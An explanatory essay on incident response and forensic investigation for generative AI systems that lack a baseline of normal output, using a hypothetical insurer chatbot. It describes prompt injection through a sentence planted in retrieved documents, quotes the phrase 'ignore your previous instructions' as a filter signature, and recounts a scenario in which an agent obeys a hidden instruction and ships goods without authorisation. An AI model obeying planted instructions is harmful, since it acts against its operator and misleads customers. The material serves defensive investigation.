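# Incident response and forensic investigation for generative AI systems without a baseline of normal output

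## What responders investigate and what they mean by normal

Incident response for generative AI involves detecting harm from a system that produces text, images, code or actions, limiting that harm, restoring the service and learning from the event. Forensic investigation reconstructs a past event from preserved evidence in a way that can withstand challenge. Both practices come from computer security, where investigators usually compare a suspicious event with a baseline, a record of how the system normally behaves. Generative models have no settled baseline, so even small cases are hard to interpret.

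Suppose an insurer runs a chatbot on its website. A customer with a burst pipe asks what the policy covers, and the chatbot says the insurer pays only if a particular plumbing firm, which it names, does the repair. The policy has no such condition. The customer hires the firm, pays far more than a local plumber would have charged, and complains after learning the truth.

The responder handling the complaint can explain the answer in at least four ways. The model may have made up the condition, since many real policies restrict repairs to approved firms and a model trained on them can easily produce such a clause. The chatbot's search function may have fetched the terms of a different product. The model's supplier may have changed it last week. Or somebody, perhaps at the plumbing firm, may have slipped a sentence into a document the chatbot reads, telling it to recommend the firm.

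Johnathon Miller, chief information security officer at Lumifi Cyber, described this difficulty to ReversingLabs, a software-security company. He said that what counts as normal for generative AI is "still evolving", and that responders often cannot tell a benign quirk from a malicious injection. He mostly blames a lack of telemetry, the automatic measurements that security teams have for older systems. This is a practitioner's impression, unsupported by measurement, and missing telemetry is only part of the problem. Better logs would show the insurer whether a planted sentence reached the model, but not whether the model would have given the same answer without it.

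An AI incident is best understood as an event in which a system's behaviour causes or threatens harm, with or without an attacker, though official definitions vary. If the definition required an attacker, responders would have to establish that there was one before they could open an investigation. A harmful or false output is a benign failure if nobody attacked the system and it was running as built, however serious the effects.

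### How the chatbot arrives at an answer

A language model writes its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns those scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to them, which is called sampling. If token *i* has the score *z_i*, its probability is exp(*z_i*/*T*) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. *T*, the temperature, is a setting that concentrates the probability on the top candidates when it is low and spreads it out when it is high. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so one unlucky early draw can change the whole answer. The same question can therefore get a correct reply one day and an invented clause the next, even though nothing in the system has broken or changed.

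In a traditional incident, as Microsoft describes it, responders replay what happened, trace a known code path and find the defect. The same input gives the same bad output, and a fix proves that the failure will not happen again. By contrast, Microsoft says the root cause in an AI system is "a probability distribution shaped by training data, context windows, and user inputs". This contrast is slightly overstated, because ordinary software also has faults that appear only under rare timing, and a sentence planted in a document is as definite a cause as a faulty line of code. Replay does differ for a generative model, however. Responders run the recorded input again, usually many times, to see how often the output recurs. If the false repair condition appears in 2% of responses, a single replay has a 98% chance of missing it, and 50 independent replays still have about a 36% chance of never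 producing it.

The investigator has to replay the context, which is everything the model received for that one response. It starts with the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions (for example, an insurer might write "Answer only questions about our products"). The conversation follows, along with any notes the system has kept from earlier ones. Many chatbots also search a retrieval store, a collection of documents such as policy terms and help pages, and paste the best matches into the context. Some can use tools to look up a claim, query a database or send an email, and the results go into the context too.

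The model receives all this as one run of text and cannot reliably distinguish the operator's instructions from a sentence in a help page. Prompt injection exploits this weakness. The term covers any text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions, whether the attacker types it into the chat or hides it in content the model reads. In the insurer's case, the customer may have typed nothing unusual.

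The serving system is the software around the model that assembles the context, sets the temperature, filters the output and selects which version of the model answers. It can fail independently of the model. For example, if it cuts off a long document halfway, the model may receive a clause about approved repairers without the exception beneath it. The provider can also change the model or serving system without telling customers, which is called a silent update.

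An investigator looking for the cause therefore looks for the component, input or change that produced the output. Attribution is the separate task of linking the output to a responsible person, organisation or AI system. An investigator who found the planted sentence on a web page and showed that it caused the answer would have established the cause. For attribution, they would still need to find out who wrote the sentence and whether the plumbing firm knew about it.

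### Stopping the harm and proving what happened

Many security teams learned from two guides by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The 2012 revision of the *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, which NIST has since replaced, divides incident response into preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and a review afterwards. Teams often repeat the middle two phases, for instance when they find more infected machines while cleaning up the first.

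NIST's *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques* (2006) divides forensic work into collection, examination, analysis and reporting. The method depends on careful handling of evidence. Analysts copy the data, compute a digest (a short numerical fingerprint) of the original and the copy to show that they match, work only on the copy, and log everyone who has held the evidence and what they did with it. The guide was not written for generative AI. OWASP, an application security group, addresses that gap in its *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025), which is for security staff without deep knowledge of the technology.

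Incident response requires less certainty than forensic analysis. NIST considers it reasonable for responders to suspect an incident when warning signs appear and to act on that suspicion, even though a server crash or an altered file may turn out to be somebody's mistake. A forensic analyst has to be willing to report that the data do not yet support a conclusion. When several explanations remain plausible, NIST says the analyst should try to prove or disprove each one.

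The aims also conflict. Microsoft puts containment ahead of investigation, which for an AI system can mean switching off a feature, adding a filter or throttling access while the investigation proceeds. But the quickest way to stop the insurer's chatbot from repeating its claim may be to rewrite the system prompt and delete every document that mentions the plumber, which destroys the evidence if nobody has saved copies. According to NIST, a snapshot of the system taken before handlers inadvertently alter it may help identify the source of a problem more than most other early steps. Collecting evidence can itself stop the business if it means taking a critical system offline for hours to copy its disks.

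An organisation also cannot simply let an attack run to learn more. Some teams divert an attacker into a sandbox, a sealed environment where they can watch, but NIST warns that an organisation that knowingly leaves a compromised system open may be liable if the attacker uses it against others. Pursuing the attacker can distract incident handlers from their main job of limiting damage to the business, because tracing an attacking machine is often slow and futile.

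In the insurer's case, the responder can spend the first hour diagnosing the problem without deciding whether it was an error or an attack. NIST partly supports this delay: if an office loses its internet connection every 12 hours, staff would diagnose the problem with the same urgency and resources whatever the cause. After the first hour, the response depends on where the clause came from. If the model generated it in error, the insurer needs tighter instructions or a check of answers against the policy text. If an attacker planted it, the insurer must find the other customers who received it, remove the sentence wherever it is stored, expect another attempt and perhaps call the police.

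### Why security work depends on a baseline

In conventional systems, responders decide what to investigate largely by comparing activity with normal behaviour. NIST tells incident handlers to study their networks, systems and applications until they can recognise abnormal behaviour, and suggests reading logs regularly as a way to learn. Handlers who know the routine entries can concentrate on the ones they cannot explain. In the same guide, NIST recommends profiling, which means measuring expected activity so that changes stand out, and lists current baselines among the resources a team should have ready. Administrators use the baseline again at the end of an incident, when they must confirm that the restored system is working normally before they close the case.

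The classic statement of the idea is Dorothy Denning's 1987 paper, *An Intrusion-Detection Model*. She hypothesized that exploiting a weakness in a computer system requires using the system abnormally, so a monitor could catch intruders by watching for abnormal use, without knowing the weakness in advance. Her model uses audit records to build profiles of measures such as how often a user logs in, how much processor time a program uses, and how many passwords fail in an hour. In one of her statistical tests, the monitor raises an alarm when a new value lies more than *d* standard deviations from the mean, with both statistics computed from past values. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 1/*d*² of values fall that far from the mean, whatever the shape of the distribution, which is at most 6.25% when *d* = 4.

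The guarantee holds only while new activity comes from the same distribution as the old. It covers false alarms and does not ensure that an intruder's activity will look unusual. NIST acknowledges that most profiling techniques struggle to detect incidents accurately and advises teams to treat profiling as one method among several. Baselines in ordinary security are therefore less reliable than a simple contrast with AI would suggest, but they do give responders useful quantities to measure. The chatbot's answer about the plumber would look normal on most of these measures because it was polite, on topic and of ordinary length.

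### Signatures, deviations and written rules

Denning's approach is anomaly detection, which looks for deviation from a baseline. The older alternative, misuse detection, looks for signatures of known attacks, as antivirus software does. *BlueBox* (2003), a paper on intrusion detection for individual computers, says that perfect versions of the two would be exact complements, since whatever is not bad is good. In practice, no list of attacks is complete, and misuse detection usually flags some innocent behaviour. Anomaly detection cannot cover all good behaviour either, and its profile has to change as people use the system differently. A patient attacker can exploit this by changing behaviour gradually, so that the profile adjusts to it.

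Written rules are another way to define normal behavior. UC Davis' *Specification-based Detection for Unix Privileged Programs* proposed writing security specifications for the programs that run with special rights on a Unix machine, then checking the programs' recorded actions against them. The motivation was that misuse detection requires investigators to know a vulnerability before they can detect its exploitation, and such vulnerabilities are often subtle. Under a specification, any action outside the rules is a violation, even if nobody has seen that attack before. A rare but legitimate action raises no alarm, provided the specification's author anticipated it.

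All three methods can be applied to the insurer's chatbot, but each has different limitations. A signature filter can search incoming documents for phrases such as "ignore your previous instructions", but an attacker can word the same request in countless ways. Microsoft regards block lists as a necessary stopgap that will fail as a permanent defence. An anomaly detector can flag a sudden rise in answers that name a plumbing firm, but it reveals little about a single answer. A written rule suits this case best, because the answer clearly breaks the rule "state no policy condition that the policy documents do not contain". However, while a machine can check the operations listed in a Unix program's specification, a person or another model usually has to judge whether free text breaks a rule about its content. Rules about tools, such as "never approve a payment above £200", are easier to enforce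 because they leave little to interpret.

The methods also provide different information. A broken rule shows that the output was bad, but not what caused it. A matching signature shows that someone may have tried an attack, though NIST points out that a network sensor can detect an attack on a machine without determining whether it succeeded. A deviation shows that something has changed, and the change could come from the attacker, the provider or the customers.

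### Typical, permitted and unchanged

Part of the trouble is that "normal" has at least three senses in this work, and NIST's advice uses all three. Administrators record average and peak network traffic by day and hour to measure what is typical. They configure a firewall to refuse everything not expressly allowed, which enforces what is permitted. They also compare a system file's checksum, a fingerprint of its contents, with last month's to check whether the file has changed. For a system file, these senses seldom conflict, because a file that matches its old checksum is usually also expected and approved.

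For a generative model, "normal" can mean typical, permitted or the same as before, and each needs a separate definition. Typical output is what the system usually produces for a given kind of input, which responders can learn only by sampling. Permitted output is what the system's written rules allow, however often it occurs. Sameness means that the outputs, or the model, system prompt, documents and settings that produce them, have not changed over time.

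Suppose a legal research assistant's rules forbid it to cite cases that do not exist. Before launch, its operator asks it a question on an obscure point of law 50 times, and 41 of the answers cite an invented case. Six months later, a lawyer asks the same question and cites the invented case from the answer in a court filing. This output is typical for that kind of question, and if a fresh set of runs gives a similar count, the assistant's behavior has not changed since launch, but the rules never permitted it. A monitor that only compared outputs with the old frequencies would raise no alarm, whereas checking citations against a court database would reveal the problem immediately.

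The disagreement gives the investigator evidence about the cause. A forbidden output that was common before launch suggests a benign failure, because no attack is needed to explain it. An attack is still possible, since an attacker could plant a false case where false cases are common. A permitted answer that suddenly becomes frequent breaks no rule, but it may be the first trace of a silent update or a tampered document. If an investigator reports only that the output was "abnormal", readers cannot tell whether it was compared with the rules or with how often such outputs occurred before.

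The insurer's responder can settle one of them in minutes by reading the policy. The others depend on records and on the access level, which is how much of the system an investigator can reach. White-box access includes the model's internals, grey-box access covers deployment records such as logs, prompts and retrieved documents, and black-box access covers only inputs and outputs. An insurer that rents its model will typically have grey-box access at best. If it kept old copies, it can check whether its own documents and system prompt have changed. To check whether the model has changed, it has to rely on the provider's word or on samples of earlier behaviour.

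## Why generative models have no settled normal output

An investigator who compares a suspicious answer with earlier ones will almost always find that the wording differs. Most of these differences mean nothing and come from the model's random choice of words, variations in the arithmetic on the provider's servers, new material in the context, changes to the model, and the fact that many requests have several acceptable answers. Better records remove only some of this uncertainty.

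### Random sampling

Because the model draws each token at random, even a short answer can be worded in an enormous number of ways. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) gives the number of possible answers to one prompt as |*V*|^*L*, where |*V*| is the size of the vocabulary and *L* is the maximum length in tokens. Meta's Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so at 250 tokens, a common length for longer answers, the number of possible answers has more than 1,200 digits. Nearly all of them are gibberish that the model would never produce, but so many sensible ones remain that a small sample may contain no two identical answers. An operator therefore cannot check a suspicious answer against a list of normal ones.

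It can, however, record how often each kind of answer occurs. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of who is responsible for harm from language models, gives the example of ten answers to one clinical question that fall by meaning into groups of seven, two and one. Entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is each group's share, measures the spread of the answers. In this example it is about 0.80, or 73% of the maximum for three groups, and the review treats a spread this wide as evidence that the model is making things up. The measure misses errors that the model repeats consistently. It also depends on how the answers are grouped. Someone has to decide whether "use an approved plumber" and "use this plumber" count as the same answer, and the difference between them cost the insurer's customer money.

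### Different answers at temperature zero

Generative models often give different answers to the same context even at temperature zero, a setting that should remove the randomness. The probability formula divides by the temperature, so software treats zero as a special case and always picks the token with the highest score.

A generative model's scores come from vast numbers of sums. Computers store the numbers in these sums with a limited number of digits, so rounding can make the total depend on the order of the additions. For example, if a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is too small to survive the rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

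Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the variation in a model's answers to changes in the size of the batch, the group of customer requests that a server processes together. Engineers often blame the unpredictable order in which parallel processor cores finish, but a graphics processor that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gets exactly the same result each time. The routines that do the sums (kernels) choose how to divide the work according to the size of the batch. When there are few requests, a kernel may split one long sum between several cores so that none sits idle, then add the partial totals. The new order of additions changes the rounding, which slightly changes the scores. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny change can reverse their order, and the rest of the answer continues from a different word. The number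 of other requests can therefore alter a customer's answer, although the text of those requests does not leak into it.

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab had a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters answer the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, writing 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". The lab then switched to kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers matched. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the same explanation and announces a deterministic mode for SGLang, a program for serving models.

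Both birthplaces are correct, so the Feynman test does not show whether numerical variation can turn a right answer into a wrong one. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) offers evidence that it can. It compares 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size, always picking the top token. One reasoning model's accuracy on AIME'24, a set of competition maths problems, varied across these set-ups with a standard deviation of up to 9% in a common 16-bit number format, but hardly varied in a 32-bit format. In reasoning models, the top two candidate tokens are often nearly tied, so a small rounding difference can easily divert a long chain of reasoning.

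Identical answers are therefore possible, but providers have had to give up speed to get them. Thinking Machines Lab needed 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. In tests for *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that required determinism slowed down every other request in its batch and cut throughput by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) reports a loss of up to 74%. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) may have made the slowdown much smaller. It reports 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal delay per token on the two models tested, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for existing deterministic modes.

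If those results hold up more widely, numerical variation will depend largely on the provider's choices. An investigator will still need to know what the provider had chosen on the day of the incident. Switching on a deterministic mode afterwards makes the replays consistent, but they may still differ from the answer the customer received.

### A context that keeps changing

A small change to the context can change the output much more than rounding does. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4 whether numbers were prime, with and without an instruction to reason step by step. The instruction raised the March 2023 version's accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0% but made almost no difference to the June version's. A baseline for one wording of a prompt may therefore be useless for another, and a measurement of how much the wording matters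 may not hold after the model changes.

The operator's instructions are part of the context too. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) recounts three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with an altered system prompt. The company blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third, but from the outside all three looked like the same kind of event.

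Most changes to the context are more ordinary. If a colleague at the insurer rewrites the help page on leaks, the chatbot may tell customers something different about burst pipes, even if nobody touches the chatbot. As Chaturvedi and colleagues note, the system a regulator inspects may not be the system that runs the following week. A long exchange with a customer may also produce a context that has never occurred before. No earlier samples exist for that context, so the investigator has to generate new ones by replay.

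### Silent updates and substituted models

Chen and colleagues showed early on how much a model's behaviour can change between versions. They gave the same 1,000 prime-number questions, at a temperature of 0.1, to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

GPT-4's lower score on identifying primes is weaker evidence of a decline in its mathematical ability than it appears. The June version called almost every number composite, which yields a score of about 50% because half the numbers were prime. It had also stopped writing out the reasoning that the prompt asked for, and its average answer had shrunk from 638.3 characters to 3.9. Customers could find out which version they were using because OpenAI offered both as dated snapshots. If OpenAI had updated the model without notice,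 they would have seen only that the answers were different.

Gao and colleagues turned the problem into a statistical test. An investigator collects answers to the same prompts from a reference model, *P*, and from the service under suspicion, *Q*. The similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same token or character. If *S* is the average similarity, the distance between the two sources is

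*D* = *S*(*P*, *P*) + *S*(*Q*, *Q*) − 2*S*(*P*, *Q*).

When both sets of answers come from the same distribution, answers from different sets resemble each other as much as answers within a set, and *D* is close to zero. To see how large *D* can get by chance, the investigator can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times, recalculating *D* each time. In trials on models that the researchers had altered, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting the alteration with about ten answers per prompt and a 5% false-alarm rate.

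They then tested 31 endpoints (the addresses at which a company serves a particular model) belonging to nine companies that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had released, even after they allowed for two levels of numerical precision. Perplexity's version of the smallest Llama 3 model differed from Meta's about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed optimisations that alter the distribution of outputs. One of the three researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, which was among the nine and passed every test. The paper discloses this connection, and the researchers published their code and a dataset of completions.

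Testing has since become cheap enough to run continuously. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. They recorded the log probabilities reported for the first token of each reply, which are the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to its most likely candidates. These values fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the method compares averages over many requests. On models the researchers had modified themselves, it could detect a single step of additional training. On the commercial endpoints, they found likely changes at a rate of 2.2 per endpoint per year at one provider, Fireworks, and 0.8 at another, Chutes. However, only 23% of the endpoints available to them through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return log probabilities.

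Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, removed that requirement by looking for prompts on which the two most likely first tokens are tied. If the gap between their scores is Δ, and no other token is close, the leading token has probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/*T*)). At a temperature *T* of 0.01, an exact tie gives each token a 50% chance, but a gap of only 0.05 gives the leading token more than 99%. A tiny change to the model can therefore make one of the two answers almost disappear, whereas the same change would have no visible effect on a prompt where one token is far ahead.

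The researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. A public changelog confirmed that in one case Together AI had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. Two other changes may have been similar swaps. For the remaining five, the only evidence is that the output changed. The study also found that many endpoints behave differently at a temperature of exactly zero than just above it, so a replay should use the exact temperature that was recorded.

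Some resellers may also supply a different model from the one they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", which resell access to well-known models without documenting how they get that access. Of 24 endpoints at three such services, 11 failed an identity check based on characteristic patterns in a model's answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% on a set of medical questions through the official service and about 37% through the resellers.

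An unstable service can also produce different answers, so the researchers report evidence of substitution only when the answers match a specific alternative model, and they accept that even a match is not proof. The services tested were undocumented resellers, so their failure rate should not be applied to an insurer that buys directly from the developer.

Newer tests try to separate substitution from ordinary differences between services. *KBF* (2026) uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, chosen because the official service answers them consistently. In an evaluation on 16 endpoints, it detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a dishonest reseller money, and raised no false alarms on 16 controls. With only 16 controls, a method that wrongly flagged one honest service in ten would still raise no false alarms about 19% of the time.

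*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares the service with an authentic copy of the model running on the investigator's own machine, using queries that a dishonest provider would struggle to recognise as a test. This works only for models whose weights the investigator can obtain, so the insurer could not do it with a closed model.

Even an authentic copy may not settle the question. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, points out that honest providers also alter output through undocumented settings, such as repetition penalties and default system prompts. An auditor therefore has to compare the service with a range of legitimate configurations rather than a single correct one. The provider may also be unaware of a problem. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure went undetected for weeks, although at their peak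 they affected 16% of requests to one of its models.

### Several right answers and many wrong ones

All of these tests compare one set of outputs with another, so they do not establish that the reference answers were good. For many requests, it is unclear what a good answer would be. A summary can be short or detailed, and a reply to an angry customer can apologise first or explain first. A monitor that flags departures from the usual choice will flag acceptable answers, but loosening it to allow every reasonable choice will let some bad answers through.

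Gao and colleagues asked two versions of Llama 3, Meta's original and one altered by Perplexity, to continue a fragment about a book of interviews with people from horror films. In three sample answers, the original named two different publishers and two different years, and once gave no publisher. The altered version named the same publisher and year all three times. An investigator who took consistency as the sign of a healthy system would have wrongly picked the altered version. Consistency also doesn't show whether the book's details were right, which an investigator would have to check in a library catalogue.

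Language models typically produce some false statements. Chaturvedi and colleagues cite two theoretical results suggesting that this problem will not disappear as products mature. The first is that a calibrated model, whose stated probabilities match how often things are true in the training data, must invent facts at a rate at least as high as the share of facts that appear only once in that data. Roughly, this is because a single appearance gives the model no pattern for distinguishing a fact from plausible alternatives. The second is that any computable language model must produce falsehoods on some inputs, whatever its size or training.

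These results show that a properly working model can invent information, so a false answer alone cannot show that a system was faulty or under attack. The results cannot be used to predict how often the insurer's own chatbot will be wrong. According to the same review, rates of false output have fallen from one release to the next, and mitigation is worthwhile.

A suspicious output's weight as evidence depends on how often it would have appeared without an attack. Suppose an attack has reached one in 1,000 of an insurer's chatbot conversations and always makes the chatbot state a false condition about repairs, while the chatbot invents the same condition in 2% of the others. In 100,000 conversations, the condition appears in all 100 that were attacked and in about 2,000 that were not, so a customer who received it has only about a 5% chance of having been in an attacked conversation. If the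 attack also always makes the chatbot name a particular plumbing firm, which it would otherwise name only once in 100,000 conversations, the chance for a customer who was given that name rises to about 99%. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why the investigator needs a measured rate for the specific claim and cannot rely on a general impression that chatbots make things up.

### Missing telemetry or inherent variability

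Johnathon Miller attributes the difficulty to missing telemetry, but in the same ReversingLabs article Kevin Bocek, chief innovation officer at the security company Venafi, attributes it to AI systems not being deterministic. He said this can make it hard to work out where an incident occurred, why it happened and how to fix it.

Microsoft's security team supports parts of both positions. It says harmful behaviour can emerge from a combination of training data, later adjustments to the model, the user's context and retrieved material, and an investigation may narrow down these factors without isolating a single defect. But it also says many organisations have not set up their AI systems to record the relevant signals, such as unusual patterns of output or shifts in the confidence scores of content filters. Privacy settings such as minimal logging, short retention and anonymised inputs also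 remove much of what an investigator would need.

If the insurer and its provider had recorded the full context, the exact model and software, the temperature, the starting value of the random-number generator and how the server did its arithmetic, they could reproduce the answer about the plumber word for word. They could also explain variation caused by random sampling, rounding, changing context and silent updates. Chauvin and colleagues mention a 2025 method that uses part of this idea, comparing a service's tokens with those of a trusted copy that starts from the same random value. Miller is therefore right about more of the problem than the word "nondeterministic" suggests, although a customer cannot collect most of these records without the provider's help.

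Randomness alone does not explain the lack of a baseline, either. Each throw of a fair die is unpredictable, but it should land on six one time in six, so a casino can detect a loaded die by counting. The insurer has no equivalent figure, because nobody knows in advance how often a chatbot should mention approved repairers when asked about a burst pipe, and the rate may change when a colleague edits a help page.

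Perfect logs would not supply that number. They would show what the chatbot said, what was in its context at the time and, if enough customers had asked similar questions, how often it had said similar things before. Whether it should have said it depends on the policy terms and the insurer's rules, and for a request such as "write a sympathetic reply", there may be no document that settles the question. Better telemetry is worth the money Miller would spend on it, but somebody also has to write down what the system is allowed to say and measure what it usually says.

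### What does stay stable

Rates over many samples can be stable even when individual answers vary. When Chauvin and colleagues sent the same letter to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for two weeks in August 2025, the probabilities it returned fluctuated between requests around a steady average. An operator that keeps its prompt, documents, settings and model version constant can measure how often a given kind of answer appears and use that rate as a baseline. It has to measure again when any of these changes, so the tests for silent updates matter even to an operator that doesn't care which model its provider is running.

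Much of the system around the model is ordinary software with a baseline of normal behaviour. A log entry should have the same fields today as yesterday. The chatbot's account either has permission to issue refunds or does not, and a rule that blocks payments above £200 should block every one of them. If any of these behaves differently, the investigator has a conventional lead, although the cause may be an authorised change.

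Stable and unstable components are easy to confuse. A data format is stable if software enforces it, but not if the model is only asked to follow it. Chen and colleagues found more formatting mistakes in the code that both GPT models wrote in June 2023 than in March. A filter that searches for a fixed phrase gives the same result every time, but one that uses another language model to judge the text has the same problems as the model it checks.

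Generative AI systems do have some baselines. The insurer can compare its documents and permissions with last month's, and with some preparation it can know how often its chatbot names a plumbing firm. But it has no baseline for the particular sentence that the customer read, because no record of normal answers could have contained it. How surprising that sentence was depends on how often the chatbot gives answers like it. The insurer will know that rate only if somebody measured it before the complaint, or can still reconstruct the same system and measure it now.

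## What existing frameworks cover and where they stop

An investigator without a baseline can still draw on published frameworks. Some set out who should do what before, during and after an incident. Others classify attacks, so that investigators in different organisations use the same name for the same method. Both kinds help once an investigator knows roughly what happened, but they leave the insurer's responder to work out whether anybody attacked the chatbot.

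### NIST's guide since 2025

In April 2025 NIST replaced the 2012 version of its incident-handling guide, SP 800-61, with revision 3. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) drops the old cycle of phases and arranges the work under the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general scheme for managing security risk. Govern, Identify and Protect cover setting policy, working out risks and putting safeguards in place. Detect, Respond and Recover cover finding and analysing possible attacks, acting on them and restoring what they damaged. For the insurer, deciding in advance who may switch off the chatbot belongs under Govern, listing the documents it searches under Identify, and studying the customer's complaint under Detect.

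The change reflects how incidents have grown. In 2012 they were fairly rare, and a team usually resolved one in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so the new edition advises teams to share lessons while they are still working on the incident. It also no longer describes in detail how to carry out a response, because the details change too often and differ too much between technologies for one fixed document. As a result, it has no instructions for examining a chatbot.

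The guide's definition of an incident also suits attacks better than errors. The first half covers events that, "without lawful authority", expose, corrupt or block access to information or a computer system, or are about to do so. The second half covers actual or threatened breaches of the law and of certain policies. All seven of the guide's examples involve an attacker. A chatbot that invents a policy condition on its own fits the definition poorly, since nobody exceeded their authority, no secret leaked and the service stayed up. The insurer's lawyers might argue that misleading a customer broke the law and therefore meets the second half, but the guide addresses only adverse cybersecurity events.

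NIST staff have acknowledged this limit. At a NIST workshop in May 2026, Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, described the guide as one for cybersecurity incidents and asked which example incidents would justify new guidance. At the same event, Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, proposed two categories. "AI under attack" covers events such as prompt injection and data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from). "Misuse or malfunction" covers harm from the use or failure of an AI system, including hallucinations (statements a model makes up). NIST plans to start with separate work on each category.

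That division makes sense for people writing guidance, who can assume a cause. The insurer's responder has a false answer but no known cause, and would not know which of the two sets of guidance to use. The division can also depend on the operator's rules. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) sorts incidents into accidents, security incidents and misuse, but counts misuse as a security incident if a hosted model was not supposed to serve the request. The same request could therefore be misuse at one company and a security incident at another with different written rules.

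NIST is also preparing a Cyber AI Profile, which applies its Cybersecurity Framework to AI. In April 2026, it was still working on the next draft after receiving more than 1,400 comments on the preliminary one (NIST, 2026).

### Tasks that the AI guides add

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project under the standards body OASIS, adds some practical detail by assigning AI tasks to each of the six functions. In its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), Govern includes deciding who may put new model weights into production, and Identify includes keeping inventories of datasets, models and prompts. To contain an incident, a team can switch to a trusted saved version of the model, slow down access or revoke leaked keys. Before relaunching, the team tests the restored model against set thresholds for performance and fairness.

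An insurer that rents its model can do only some of this. It can keep an inventory of its prompts and documents and revoke its own keys, but it cannot retrain the provider's model, and it can return to an earlier version only if the provider still offers one.

OWASP's guide adds specialist roles to the response plan. It proposes a prompt-injection analyst who reproduces malicious prompts and confirms harm linked to invented content, a data scientist who measures changes in the model's performance, and a governance lead who decides whether to return to an earlier version or shut the model down. In an organisation with fewer than 200 employees, five to seven people would share these roles alongside their ordinary work. These roles matter for the plumber complaint because a conventional security analyst could check who had logged in to the chatbot's server but might not know how to replay the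 customer's conversation.

The *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), from Japan's AI Safety Institute, introduces a concept called AI-IRS and focuses on two properties of a system, observability and controllability. Observability is how well a team can follow the system's data flow, internal state and basis for decisions. Controllability is how well the team can limit the effects of a failure, preferably by disabling only the part that caused it. A system can have either property without the other.

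The insurer can switch off its chatbot but may be unable to trace the answer about the plumber. The AI Safety Institute calls this combination "limited observation" and expects it to lead to excessive countermeasures. For example, the insurer might close the whole service because it cannot tell which document caused the problem. Better tracing therefore helps the business as well as the investigation.

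The approach book is more persuasive about these gaps than about its remedy. It says AI updates itself during operation, which is an overstatement for most commercial chatbots, whose weights stay fixed between releases while the documents, memory and software around them change. It also proposes an AI system that would infer the causes of incidents from recorded data. In one of its scenarios, a planning agent reads a report containing a hidden instruction and ships goods without authorisation. The developer insists that the model is normal, the provider blames an unexpected command, and the investigation stalls. In the improved version of the scenario, an incident-response AI finds the abnormal instruction in the logs and the system blocks the shipment.

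The scenario is hypothetical, and its writers decided at the outset that an injection had caused the shipment. It illustrates why a company would want such records, but offers no evidence that an AI system could distinguish a planted instruction from an ordinary mistake when nobody knows the answer. (Readers who compare the documents should also know that the approach book credits revision 3 of the NIST guide with the phases of revision 2.)

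In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that works for the US intelligence agencies, expects that finding the cause of an incident may take weeks. It wants every AI system to have a short-term containment plan before deployment that states what to do with the system during that time. Responders can use such a plan before deciding whether the incident is an error or an attack, so it suits the insurer's position unusually well.

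### A broad definition and narrower procedures

OWASP's guide defines an AI incident broadly enough to include an unexplained false answer. The definition covers any event in which an AI system's "behavior or misbehavior leads to unintended, harmful, or risk-elevating outcomes", and requires neither an attacker nor a security breach.

OWASP's definition is broader than the OECD one, which the guide recommends before giving its own. The OECD definition requires that the development, use or malfunction of an AI system lead to specific harms. Taken literally, the word "unintended" in OWASP's definition would cover a chatbot that replied in French to an English question. An operator that adopted this wording would need a threshold for opening a case, so that its staff didn't spend their time on trivial ones.

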